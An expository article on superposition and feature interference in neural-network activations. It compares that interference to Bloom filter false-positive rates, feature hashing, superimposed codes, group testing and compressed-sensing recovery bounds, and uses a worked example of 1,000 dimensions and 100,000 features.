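# Bloom filters, hashing and compressed sensing as predictors of feature interference in neural networks

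## How packed features interfere, and what a bound must specify

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers, called activations. If a layer has d activations, each list is a point in a d-dimensional activation space. Researchers who study the internals of language models try to explain these points in terms of features, which are properties of the input, such as "is in French", whose values the network represents. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions. If they do, the features must share space, and reading one feature off the activations also picks up a little of the others. This unwanted signal is called interference, or crosstalk.

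Researchers in other fields studied similar problems earlier. A Bloom filter, a data structure from computer science, records a set of items in a short row of bits. It sometimes reports an item that was never added, and a formula gives the rate of these false positives. Compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, reconstructs a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements if most of the numbers are zero, and its theorems state how many measurements are enough. Whether these results also predict the errors in a neural network depends on how well the network fits their assumptions.

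### Features as directions

In the usual model each feature i has a feature direction aᵢ, a vector of length 1 in activation space. When the feature is active, the network adds this vector, scaled by the feature's value xᵢ. With m possible features, the activation vector y is

y = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + xₘaₘ + r

where r stands for whatever the features leave out. On any one input most of the values are zero. The letter k stands for the number of active features, and "sparsity" means that k is small compared with m: a sentence about French cooking has no use for the features that concern chess openings or tax law.

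Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this format suits networks because most of their computation is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step. The features can still be complicated functions of the text, because only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so any further direction must overlap with at least one of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives a short argument for the minimum overlap among m feature directions of unit length. The inner products of all pairs of directions form an m × m matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to m, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the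 squared eigenvalues, which is therefore at least m²/d. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution of m leaves at least m(m − d)/d for the squared overlaps between different features. When m is much larger than d, this averages at least about 1/d per pair, which corresponds to a typical overlap of about 1/√d, or roughly 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions.

Overlaps of that size are small, and the number of directions whose overlaps all stay below a fixed limit can grow exponentially with d. A network that tolerates slight overlap could therefore hold far more features than dimensions, and the superposition hypothesis is the claim that real networks do this. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses the term superposition only when the directions overlap and some decoder can still read the features back to a stated accuracy. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026)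 traces the modern form of the idea to studies of embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in trained toy autoencoders, small networks that compress artificial features and rebuild them.

The evidence for large models is less direct, and much of it comes from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. According to the post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, and these captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons. The post warns against treating polysemanticity and superposition as the same phenomenon. If two features lie along the perpendicular axes of two neurons and are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the features remain perpendicular and do not interfere.

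*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) measured overlaps directly in the output layer of language models, which has one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). The mean squared overlap between these vectors falls roughly as 1/d as the model's width d grows, and the paper concludes that language models operate in strong superposition. The scaling fits the counting argument, but tokens normally outnumber dimensions by design, so some overlap was unavoidable, and the result does not settle how many features a hidden layer holds. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

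### What a linear readout picks up

A linear readout estimates a feature by one fixed inner product with the activation vector, possibly followed by a threshold. If bᵢ is the readout vector for feature i, the result splits into three parts:

⟨bᵢ, y⟩ = ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ xⱼ + ⟨bᵢ, r⟩

The first term is the signal, the sum over all other features is the crosstalk, and the last term is the residual. Only active features contribute to the crosstalk.

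The simplest choice is to read each feature along its own direction, bᵢ = aᵢ, which makes the signal exactly xᵢ. Other choices can do better. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the example of a "cat" and a "happy" feature whose directions overlap. A cat readout perpendicular to the happy direction, and a happy readout perpendicular to the cat direction, recover both features without error. Interference therefore depends on the overlap between one feature's readout vector and the other's direction. When m > d, the features cannot all be read without error, because the m × m matrix of inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ has rank at most d and would have to equal the identity, which has rank m.

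Often we only need to know whether a feature is active. Suppose that active features have the value 1, that each readout uses the feature's own direction, and that the threshold is 0.5. Ignoring the residual, an inactive feature reads as active (a false positive) when its crosstalk exceeds 0.5, and an active feature reads as inactive (a false negative) when its crosstalk is −0.5 or lower. Crosstalk of the opposite sign does not cause an error in either case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, also notes that all k active features disturb an inactive one, while only the other k − 1 disturb an active one. This difference is slight. A bigger difference is that each input offers m − k chances of a false positive and only k of a false negative.

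### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through a case small enough to solve completely, in which two features share one dimension. Feature 1 has the direction +1 and feature 2 the direction −1, so the activation is y = x₁ − x₂. Each feature independently has the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The readout is ReLU(y) for feature 1 and ReLU(−y) for feature 2, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

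| Active features | Probability | y | Readout of features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 |
| only 1 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| only 2 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 |
| both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 (both wrong) |

The readout is wrong only when both features fire, and it then gives two false negatives. At p = 0.01, this happens on one input in 10,000. Readouts are commonly scored by R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains. Each feature's expected squared error is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.99 at p = 0.01 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. Giving the whole dimension to feature 1 and dropping feature 2 would produce a total expected squared error of p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half.

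A purely linear estimate is much less accurate. The best one for feature 1 is p + y/2, and its R² is exactly 1/2 however rare the features are, because half of the variance in y comes from feature 2 and a linear function can't zero out the negative values. But y still works for detection, since a threshold of 0.5 on it gives the right answer for feature 1 in every row of the table except the last, just as it does with the ReLU.

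In the last row, "neither" and "both" cannot be told apart, because they produce the same activation. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) shows the same kind of collision with colours. If red, green and blue are directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, a dark red with components (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with components (1, 2/3, 2/3). If no colour may use more than two of the three components, each point represents only one colour.

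### What a capacity claim has to fix

The number of features that fit into d dimensions depends on several choices, all of which already arise with two features. One is the decoder, the procedure that turns activations back into feature values. Shi and colleagues distinguish four classes of decoder. The first is linear maps, with an optional added constant. The second also applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as a ReLU, to each output. The third is sparse recovery, which looks for all active features jointly and relies on few of them being active. The fourth allows any procedure. A typical next layer of a network belongs to the second class, and so does the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as sparse sums of directions. Sparse recovery generally takes many steps of computation, so a theorem about it describes what the activations contain,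 which may be more than the next layer can use in a single step.

The number of dimensions needed, d, depends heavily on the decoder. Garg and colleagues proved that d must grow nearly as k² for a single linear map to read every possible set of k active features, while classical compressed sensing needs only k log(m/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor. They also proved that adding a threshold or a ReLU does not remove the near-quadratic growth. This is consistent with the two-feature case, where the ReLU did far better than any linear estimate, because the two results use different criteria. Shi and colleagues score the average error in the values, which rare failures barely affect. Garg and colleagues require correct detection for every combination of active features.

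A uniform guarantee holds for every possible set of k active features, while a per-input guarantee holds with high probability for a given or random set. In the two-feature case, the ReLU readout has a uniform guarantee for k = 1 but not for k = 2, and for random inputs it is right with probability 1 − p². Ivanitskiy and colleagues isolate the effect of the choice of guarantee by keeping the ReLU readout and the values of 0 and 1 fixed. For random sets of active features with well-spread directions, their readout finds exactly the right features for k up to the order of d/log m. For all sets, k can reach only the order of √d. The limit is lower because a random set produces crosstalk of both signs, most of which cancels, whereas a uniform guarantee must also cover the set whose crosstalk all has the same sign.

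Vompa finds the same gap. A d of order k log m is enough for a linear readout of any one set fixed in advance, compared with k² log m for all sets. The probability in the fixed-set result also covers the random choice of directions. A trained network has only one arrangement of directions, and some sets may fail in it.

The tolerated error matters as much, and a bound must specify whether it applies to one feature or to a whole input. With 100,000 features, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 per feature yields about ten false positives on every input. The same distinction affects the limit derived in the post *some costs of superposition*. The post takes √(8 ln m / d), an estimate for the worst pair of directions, as the typical overlap, lets the crosstalk add up like a random walk, and arrives at k < d/(8 ln m). A commenter objected that the typical overlap between random directions is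 smaller. With an overlap of 1/√d, the limit becomes k < d, which is about 92 times higher when m is 100,000. This higher limit keeps the typical crosstalk on one feature below the signal, but if none of the m features may go wrong, the limit again includes a logarithm of m.

Finally, a bound depends on the distribution of the feature values. Ivanitskiy and colleagues allow only 0 and 1, because a feature active at 0.05 would be too weak to distinguish from crosstalk. A bound also depends on which features occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on lists of the words that appear in passages of text, and found that the direction for "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The two words often appear together, so the crosstalk between them usually had the right sign. Such crosstalk can help with common combinations and cause errors on rare ones, such as "Christmas" with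 "July". Formulas that treat the active features as independent leave out this effect.

Shi and colleagues observe that many bounds that seem to contradict each other differ in one of these choices. A fixed example shows the differences. Suppose a layer has d = 1,000 dimensions and m = 100,000 possible features, of which k = 20 are active on each input. Every active feature has the value 1, and a feature is read as active when its readout exceeds 0.5. If all features are equally common, each is active on one input in 5,000. Each input then has 99,980 chances of a false positive and 20 of a false negative, and a uniform guarantee would have to cover about 4 × 10⁸¹ different sets of 20 features. These are round numbers chosen for comparing formulas. The features of a trained network are usually unknown, so nobody can yet say what m and k are for a real language model.

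## Theory from data structures: Bloom filters, hashing and superimposed codes

In the fixed example, a readout has to decide for each of 100,000 features whether it is among the 20 active ones. A Bloom filter similarly decides whether an item is in a set. Its d bits correspond to a layer's d activations, and the k items in the set correspond to the active features. Burton Bloom introduced the filter in 1970 for a hyphenation program (Broder and Mitzenmacher, 2004, *Network Applications of Bloom Filters*). Simple rules hyphenate most words correctly, and the filter held the exceptions that needed a dictionary lookup. A false positive caused one unnecessary lookup.

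### The false-positive rate of a Bloom filter

The filter starts as a row of d zeros. It uses h hash functions, each a fixed rule that maps any item to a position between 1 and d as if the position were chosen at random. To add an item, the program computes its h positions and sets the bit at each one to 1, leaving any bit that is already 1 unchanged. To test an item, the program computes the same h positions and checks the bits there. If any bit is 0, the item was never added. If all h bits are 1, the program reports the item as present.

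An item in the set always passes this test, so the filter has no false negatives. An absent item passes only if the other items happen to have filled all of its positions. Adding k items takes hk random writes, and each write misses a given bit with probability 1 − 1/d. The bit is therefore still 0 with probability (1 − 1/d)^(hk), which is very close to e^(−hk/d). That leaves a share of about 1 − e^(−hk/d) of the bits at 1, and all h positions of the absent item must fall on them:

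false-positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−hk/d))^h

More hash functions give an absent item more chances to hit a 0, but they leave fewer zeros. To find the best number, let p = e^(−hk/d) be the share of zeros. Then h = −(d/k) ln p, and the logarithm of the false-positive rate is −(d/k) · ln p · ln(1 − p). This expression is symmetric in p and 1 − p and is lowest at p = 1/2. The best filter is therefore half full, with h = (d/k) ln 2 and a false-positive rate of (1/2)^h, or about 0.6185^(d/k). Each additional bit per item cuts the rate by about 38%.

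With d = 1,000 and k = 20, the best h is 34.7, which rounds to 35. The 20 × 35 = 700 writes set about 50.3% of the bits to 1, so an absent feature reads as present with probability 0.5034³⁵, or about 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹. This calculation assumes the share of ones equals its average. Broder and Mitzenmacher show that the share stays close to the average, and allowing for the variation raises the false positive rate here by only about a fifth. Across the 99,980 absent features, a rate of about 4 in 10¹¹ gives one false positive in roughly 250,000 inputs.

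### The fewest bits that could do the job

A counting argument gives a limit for every possible design. Suppose a data structure has d bits, no false negatives and a false-positive rate of at most ε. A given string of bits then accepts at most k + ε(m − k) items, and it can stand only for sets made up of items that it accepts. There are 2^d strings, and together they must cover all sets of k items out of m. Writing C(m, k) for the number of such sets,

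2^d · C(k + ε(m − k), k) ≥ C(m, k)

If k is small compared with the number of false positives allowed, this simplifies to d ≥ k log₂(1/ε), or log₂(1/ε) bits per stored item. A Bloom filter with the best h needs about 1.44 (1/ln 2) times as many bits. At a false-positive rate of 1%, storing 20 items takes at least 133 bits, and a Bloom filter uses 192.

Other designs need less space than a Bloom filter. A perfect hash function, which gives each stored item its own slot, reaches the limit of log₂(1/ε) bits per item if every slot holds a short random fingerprint of its item, but any change to the set requires a slow recomputation. *Fingerprint Filters Are Optimal* (Kuszmaul, Liang and Zhou, 2025) proves that a filter that allows insertions and deletions needs log₂(1/ε) + 1.44 bits per item when the error rate ε is small. The constant 1.44 is log₂ e, which is added here but multiplies log₂(1/ε)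 in the Bloom filter.

The short formula fails in the running example. At an error of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹, it gives a minimum of 693 bits, but 271 bits are enough to identify the set exactly, since 271 is the base-2 logarithm of 4 × 10⁸¹, the number of possible sets. The full inequality correctly gives 271 bits, because an error this small allows practically no false positives. The 1,000-bit filter therefore uses about 3.7 times the minimum, not the familiar 1.44 times.

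For this m and k, the short formula gives too large a value whenever the error rate is below about 1 in 12,000. An error rate of 1 in 100,000 still means one false positive per input on average, so any rate that leaves most inputs with no false positives is in the range where the formula is invalid. The filter's extra bits make it easier to read, because a test looks at only 35 positions, while decoding the compact list means working out the whole set.

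### Every set, or almost every set

The rate of 4 in 10¹¹ is an average over random hash functions. With fixed functions, the same sets produce false positives every time. In a typical 1,000-bit filter, more than 10⁷⁶ of the 4 × 10⁸¹ possible sets would produce at least one.

Superimposed codes, which Kautz and Singleton proposed in 1964, are in effect Bloom filters with bit positions chosen so that no set of k items causes a false positive. Each item gets a codeword of d bits, and the 1s in any k codewords together never cover all the 1s in another item's codeword.

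Random codes show why the guarantee takes so many bits. If the expected number of failing pairs in a random code of a given length is below one, at least one code of that length has none. The example contains about 4 × 10⁸⁶ ways to pair a set of 20 with an item outside it. Lowering the failure rate by a factor of e takes about 2k extra bits, and the logarithm of the number of sets is of order k log(m/k). The product of the two gives a length of order k² log(m/k), which is about 8,400 bits in the example.

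*Ultra-Resilient Superimposed Codes* (De Marco and Kowalski, 2025) reviews the known bounds on the length of superimposed codes. Erdős, Frankl and Füredi proved an upper bound of order k² log(m/k), and several proofs give a lower bound of order k² log m / log k. These bounds differ by at most a factor of about log k, so the length must grow almost quadratically with k.

A code that only has to work for a typical set can be far shorter. The sharpest results come from group testing, where a laboratory mixes samples into pools to find the few infected ones. A pool tests positive if it contains at least one infected sample, so the list of results is the OR of the infected samples' codewords. *Improved Group Testing Rates with Constant Column Weight Designs* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2016) analyses a decoder that clears every sample in a negative pool and reports all the others, which is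 the same as running a Bloom filter query on every sample. With a random set and a random code, the decoder almost surely succeeds once the number of tests is slightly above (k log₂ m)/ln 2, and below that threshold it keeps failing.

The threshold is asymptotic. In the running example it is 479 bits, and a Bloom filter of that length still makes one false positive per input on average. Reducing this to one per 100 inputs takes about 670 bits. Aldridge and colleagues also found that setting each bit at random requires 31% more bits than giving every item the same number of positions.

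A decoder that considers all items together can use fewer bits than one that tests each item separately. As the survey *Group Testing* (2019) explains, any decoder needs at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets, which is 271 bits in the example. For k up to about the cube root of m, which includes the example, random tests come arbitrarily close to this limit as m grows, provided the decoder may search over whole sets. Testing one item at a time therefore takes about 1.8 times as many bits here, a modest increase compared with the one needed for a guarantee that covers every set.

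### Adding items with random signs

A layer adds feature directions, whereas a Bloom filter combines codewords with OR. The data structure closest to a layer is feature hashing. Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009) studied a signed version of it in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*. One hash function assigns each item to one of d positions, and another assigns it a sign, +1 or −1. To store an item with value xᵢ, the program multiplies the value by the sign and adds the result to the number at the item's position. To read the item, it multiplies the number at that position by the same sign.

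This is a linear readout. The feature direction aᵢ is a vector with +1 or −1 at one position and zeros elsewhere, the stored vector is y = Σ xᵢaᵢ, and the reading is ⟨aᵢ, y⟩. The crosstalk comes from the overlaps ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩. Two features share a position with probability 1/d, in which case their overlap is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Otherwise it is 0, so the overlap has mean 0 and variance 1/d. Because the signs are independent, the contributions of different active features are uncorrelated and their variances add up. If k features are active with value 1, the crosstalk has variance k/d on an inactive feature and (k − 1)/d on an active one. In the example, the variance is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.14.

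Random signs make the crosstalk on an absent item average zero. Without them, if we kept the Bloom filter's 35 positions per item, replaced OR with ordinary addition and divided each reading by 35, the crosstalk would average hk/d = 0.7, which is above the threshold of 0.5. With random signs, the variance is k/d however many positions each item uses. Two items with h positions each, holding ±1/√h, share h²/d positions on average, and each shared position contributes ±1/h, so each of the k items present adds 1/d to the variance.

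The false-positive rate depends on the shape of the crosstalk distribution as well as its variance. With one position per item, the crosstalk is zero for about 98% of absent features and usually a full +1 or −1 for the rest. About 1% of absent features, or 1,000 per input, are therefore wrongly read as active. If each direction instead spreads over all 1,000 dimensions, the crosstalk is close to a bell curve, and the threshold lies 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. The rate is then about 2 in 10,000, which still gives 20 false positives per input. Weinberger and colleagues' bound on large errors reflects this difference because it includes the largest single entry as well as the variance. For one position per item in this example, the term with the largest entry is about eight times the variance term, and the bound exceeds 1, so it does not rule out any error rate.

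Count sketch, a related structure for estimating frequencies in data streams, reduces such errors by keeping several independent rows of signed sums and taking the median of their estimates. Splitting the 1,000 numbers into five rows of 200 lowers the false-positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000, because three rows must now be wrong at once. Taking the median makes the readout nonlinear, whereas averaging the rows would keep it linear and give an ordinary signed code with five positions per item.

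Feature hashing works in practice even when possible features far outnumber positions. Weinberger and colleagues built personal spam filters for 433,167 email users by treating each combination of a user and a word as a separate feature. That made 16 trillion possible features, which they hashed into about 4 million positions. The personal filters let through up to 30% less spam than one shared filter. Most of the possible features never occur, and any one email activates only a few, so k was small even though m was huge. The filters were also trained on the hashed features, which probably let the weights adjust to some of the collisions.

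### Hyperdimensional set codes

Hyperdimensional computing, a brain-inspired way of computing with long random vectors, is even closer to the model of features as directions. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) give each symbol a random codeword, for instance d entries of +1 or −1, and represent a set by the sum of its symbols' codewords. A symbol counts as present if the inner product of its codeword with the sum is at least half the codeword's squared length. If the codewords are scaled to length 1, this rule is the threshold readout at 0.5.

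The guarantee for every set depends on the coherence μ, the largest overlap between two different codewords. The crosstalk on any symbol is at most kμ, so decoding is always correct if μ < 1/(2k). For random signs, the probability that some pair overlaps by more than μ is at most m² e^(−μ²d/2). Keeping this probability small requires d to grow as k² log m. In the example, μ has to be below 1/40, and a 99% chance of achieving this requires about 88,000 dimensions. This saves little, since 100,000 dimensions would give every feature its own perpendicular direction. Choosing the directions more carefully would not remove most of this requirement, because the near-quadratic lower bound of Garg and colleagues would still apply.

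For one set fixed in advance, Thomas and colleagues bound the whole sum of overlaps rather than only the largest overlap between a pair. The probability that any absent symbol is read as present is at most 2m e^(−d/(8k)), so d of order k log m is enough to keep it small. By this bound, about 2,700 dimensions are enough to keep the example's chance of failure at the same 1%. At 1,000 dimensions the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing, which is consistent with the estimate of 20 false positives per input.

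### Where a layer departs from a Bloom filter

Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, put several of these schemes into a common form that starts by adding the codewords of the items present. The hyperdimensional code above keeps the sum, another variant replaces each entry with its sign, and a Bloom filter uses codewords of zeros and ones and caps each entry at 1. A counting Bloom filter has no cap, so it also supports deletion.

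The cap accounts for much of the Bloom filter's accuracy. The filter tests an item with an inner product followed by a threshold. It counts the ones at the item's h positions and accepts the item if the count is h. In the example, every present item scores exactly 35, whatever else the filter holds, while absent items score 17.6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. The threshold can therefore be set at 35, the maximum score, which is almost six standard deviations above the average for absent items. In a plain sum, the readings of present items vary too, so the threshold has to lie between the two groups.

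Both error rates still fall exponentially in d/k. The rate is about e^(−0.48d/k) for the Bloom filter and roughly e^(−0.125d/k) for a dense signed sum, so the sum needs nearly four times as many dimensions for the same exponent. The Bloom filter formula's dependence on d/k should carry over to a layer that adds its features, but its constant should not. The absence of false negatives should not carry over either, because negative crosstalk can push an active feature below the threshold.

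Activations are also real numbers, and a layer of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each holds 16,000 bits, far more than the minimum of 271. The extra precision does not help a linear readout much. Thomas and colleagues note that entries of the sum can be clipped at around ±√k with negligible loss, and Clarkson and colleagues proved that d of order k log m is still enough for a typical set after every entry is rounded to its sign. In the example, rounding to signs narrows the gap between active and inactive readings from 7.1 to 5.6 standard deviations.

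This holds only if the program rounds once, at the end. If it rounds after every addition, the trace of the first item halves each time, and Clarkson and colleagues found that the code loses that item exponentially fast. Vompa's fixed-set bound covers any mixture of real feature values up to 1, but weakly active features can still disappear in the crosstalk.

The hardest difference to correct for is that a network learns its directions, while a Bloom filter's hash functions scatter items without regard to their meaning. In a Bloom filter, every absent item is therefore equally likely to be a false positive. Learned directions often place related features close together, so crosstalk probably falls mostly on features related to the active ones. An average of k/d over all features could hide a much higher error rate for a few of them.

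Learned storage can also take less space than the lower bound for random sets. Rae, Bartunov and Lillicrap (2019), in *Meta-Learning Neural Bloom Filters*, trained a network to store sets in a memory, with learned addresses in place of hash functions and addition in place of OR. When the sets had no structure, training produced something similar to a known variant of the Bloom filter. On a highly structured database task, the network needed about 30 times less space than a Bloom filter. The lower bound assumes that all sets of k items are equally likely, so this result does not contradict it. The features active in a sentence are not a random selection either, so the count of 4 × 10⁸¹ sets overstates how many a layer must distinguish.

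### Three candidates for the set

Comparisons between language models and Bloom filters can refer to quite different things, and the letters in the formulas change their meaning accordingly.

| What the set contains | Possible items, m | Items present, k | Storage, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active on an input | all features of the layer | active features | dimensions of the layer |
| Tokens in a context | the vocabulary | distinct tokens so far | size of the summary of the context |
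| Facts stored in weights | plausible statements | known facts | bits of memory in the weights |

For active features, the signed sum is the better model, but m and k are unknown.

A program reading a text could keep a Bloom filter of the words seen so far, which would fill up as the text went on. With 1,000 bits and the number of hash functions, h, fixed at 35, going from 20 words to 40 raises the false-positive rate from 4 in 10¹¹ to about 5 in 100,000, and at 100 words it reaches 34%. In a dense signed sum, the same increase in words raises the rate only from 0.02% to 0.6%. Since tokens are easy to count, an experimenter could tell the two schemes apart by how errors grow with context length. But a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, keeps separate vectors for each token and can compare a new token with all of them. The formulas apply only where some part of the network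 compresses the context into a fixed-size vector.

When the set consists of facts, training stores it in the network's weights. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) treats every plausible statement as a possible item and the known facts as the set, so a confident false statement is a false positive. Its theorem relates the memory needed per fact to how differently the model scores facts and non-facts.

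The right measure of storage in this case is the number of connections, not the width of a layer. *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories* (Gritsenko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2017) surveys older models of associative memory, which store patterns in the connections between neurons. A Hopfield network, the best-known of these models, holds about 0.14 random patterns per neuron when half of the entries in each pattern are active, or about 140 patterns for 1,000 neurons. It can hold more patterns than it has neurons if the patterns are sparse, because each sparse pattern carries less information and a network of 1,000 neurons has about a million connections in which to store it.

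## Theory from compressed sensing: how many dimensions sparse recovery needs

With 1,000 dimensions and 20 active features, applying a threshold to each feature's reading separately gives about 20 false positives per input. Compressed sensing solves for all the active features together, and its theorems imply that, for random directions, the same 1,000 activations contain enough information to find them without error. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls compressed sensing the nearest classical analogue of superposition.

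### Choosing among infinitely many solutions

Let the feature directions be the columns of a matrix A with d rows and m columns. Without the residual, the activation vector is y = Ax, where x lists the values of all m features. At most k of these values are nonzero, so x is "k-sparse". The decoder recovers x from A and y. Because there are more unknowns than equations (m > d), infinitely many vectors fit y, and the decoder has to use sparsity to identify the right one.

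In principle, recovering a k-sparse x from y takes only 2k + 1 dimensions, or 41 in the running example. If two k-sparse vectors gave the same y, A would map their difference, which has at most 2k nonzero entries, to zero. *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) points out that random directions in 2k + 1 dimensions rule this out, because any 2k of them are linearly independent. But the obvious way to find x is to try sets of 20 features one after another, and there are 4 × 10⁸¹ of them. The 41 numbers must also be precise, because identifying the set takes 271 bits, or 6.6 bits per number, not counting the bits needed for the values.

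Basis pursuit is a practical alternative. Among all vectors x with Ax = y, it uses linear programming to find the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values.

An example with three feature directions in a plane shows why minimising the sum of absolute values favours sparse answers. Let a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and let only feature 3 be active, with value 1. Then y = (0.6, 0.8) and the three linear readings are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so all three features would count as active at a threshold of 0.5. Every solution of Ax = y has the form (0.6(1 − t), 0.8(1 − t), t). Its absolute values sum to 1.4|1 − t| + |t|, which is smallest at t = 1, where only feature 3 is active. Minimising the sum of squares would instead give t = 1/2 and spread the activity over all three features. Geometrically, the sum of absolute values is the length of a path from the origin to y made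 of steps along the feature directions, and the shortest such path is the straight line along a₃.

Basis pursuit can also return the wrong features. If features 1 and 2 are active with values 0.6 and 0.8, y is the same as before, so the method again returns feature 3 alone.

Any competing solution differs from x by a vector v with Av = 0. Adding v lowers the sum of absolute values by at most the total of |vᵢ| over the active features, and raises it by the total over the inactive ones. Basis pursuit therefore succeeds if every such v has less than half of its total on the active features. With random directions and enough dimensions, every v is spread over so many entries that no 20 of them make up half the total.

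### Restricted isometry and the order k log(m/k)

The usual way to guarantee this for all sets is the restricted isometry property. A matrix has it for sparsity k, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖² for every k-sparse x

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Any k feature directions are then close to perpendicular as a group. If the property holds for sparsity 2k with a small enough δ, different k-sparse vectors stay well apart in activation space, and basis pursuit recovers every one of them exactly.

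For two features, δ equals the coherence μ. For larger groups, coherence alone guarantees only δ ≤ (k − 1)μ, the worst case, in which all the overlaps reinforce one another. Keeping this bound small again requires d of order k². In a group of random directions, most of the overlaps cancel, so δ grows only roughly as the square root of k.

Counting the sets then gives the number of dimensions needed. For one fixed set of k random directions, the probability of violating the property falls exponentially with d, at a rate that does not depend on k once d is well above k. The logarithm of the number of sets is of order k log(m/k), so a d of that order is enough to make a violation in any of them unlikely. Reducing the failure rate by a factor of e takes a constant number of dimensions here, whereas it took about 2k bits in the superimposed codes of the last section, which is why they needed k².

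*Nearly-optimal bounds for sparse recovery in generic norms* (2015) credits the upper bound to Candès, Romberg and Tao (2006), and the matching lower bound to Donoho (2006) and to *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* by Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011).

The lower bound includes a logarithm, unlike the 2k + 1 dimensions above, because it applies to stable recovery. In this task the input need not be exactly sparse, and the total error of the answer may be at most C times that of the best k-sparse approximation. The proof by Do Ba and colleagues starts with many k-sparse vectors of zeros and ones, any two of which differ in at least k places. The logarithm of their number can be of order k log(m/k). Around each vector is a small ball of inputs, formed by adding small errors that need not be sparse. When A maps these balls into d dimensions, their images cannot overlap. If they did, the decoder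 would have to return the same answer for inputs near two distant vectors, and that answer could not be close enough to both. All the images lie within the image of one larger ball, which has (4 + 2C)^d times the volume of each small image. So d must be at least the logarithm of the number of vectors divided by log(4 + 2C).

The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) stress that the bound is information-theoretic and holds even for decoders with unlimited computing power. The logarithm remains even if A is random and only has to succeed on any given x with probability 3/4. It is needed because the encoding is linear; a program that stored the k largest values and their positions would need only 2k numbers. It also depends on unfavourable leftovers, because when Do Ba and colleagues drew the leftovers at random from the ball, order k dimensions were enough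 to identify the same well-separated vectors.

The constant in the lower bound is small, so the bound shows how d must grow but is of little use for estimating d itself. For the running example with C = 2, the bound is 35 dimensions, fewer than the 40 that uniqueness already requires.

### The abrupt limit of basis pursuit

For random directions, much sharper numbers exist. Donoho and Tanner found that when m is much larger than d, basis pursuit recovers almost all k-sparse vectors if

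d > 2k ln(m/d)

and fails on a substantial share of them if d is slightly smaller. Their argument is geometric. The vectors whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a polytope, an octahedron in the case of three features, and A projects it from m dimensions down to d. Each combination of k active features with given signs corresponds to a face, and basis pursuit recovers that combination if its face is still on the surface after the projection. The share of faces that survive is therefore the success rate, and in high dimensions this share drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a narrow range of k.

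With k = 20 and m = 100,000, the formula gives 241 dimensions. To cover every set, the exact expression behind their results gives about 700. (Their simplified formula for this case, 2ek ln(m/(d√π)), gives about 510, but it is accurate only when d/m is extremely small.)

| Decoder and guarantee | Dimensions for k = 20, m = 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Search over all sets, no noise | 41 |
| Basis pursuit, almost all sets | 241 |
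| Basis pursuit, all sets | about 700 |
| Threshold on linear readings, one fixed set, 99% bound | about 2,700 |
| Threshold on linear readings, all sets, 99% bound | about 88,000 |

A layer of 1,000 dimensions is thus more than large enough. Basis pursuit would work there up to k = 108 for almost all sets and up to about 30 for all sets. For almost all sets, *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms* (2012) gives a formula for the exact limiting curve, which puts the limit at 107. The limit for all sets is less certain. *Living on the edge* (2013) noted that nobody had yet proved that a sharp transition exists for all sets when k is proportional to m, so about 30 is a safe value of k, and larger ones might also work.

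The linear readout degrades gradually as k grows. Basis pursuit makes no errors at 20, 40 or 90 active features, but somewhat above 108, nearly every output differs at least slightly from x. A smooth rise in a network's errors as k grows would therefore be evidence against a decoder like basis pursuit.

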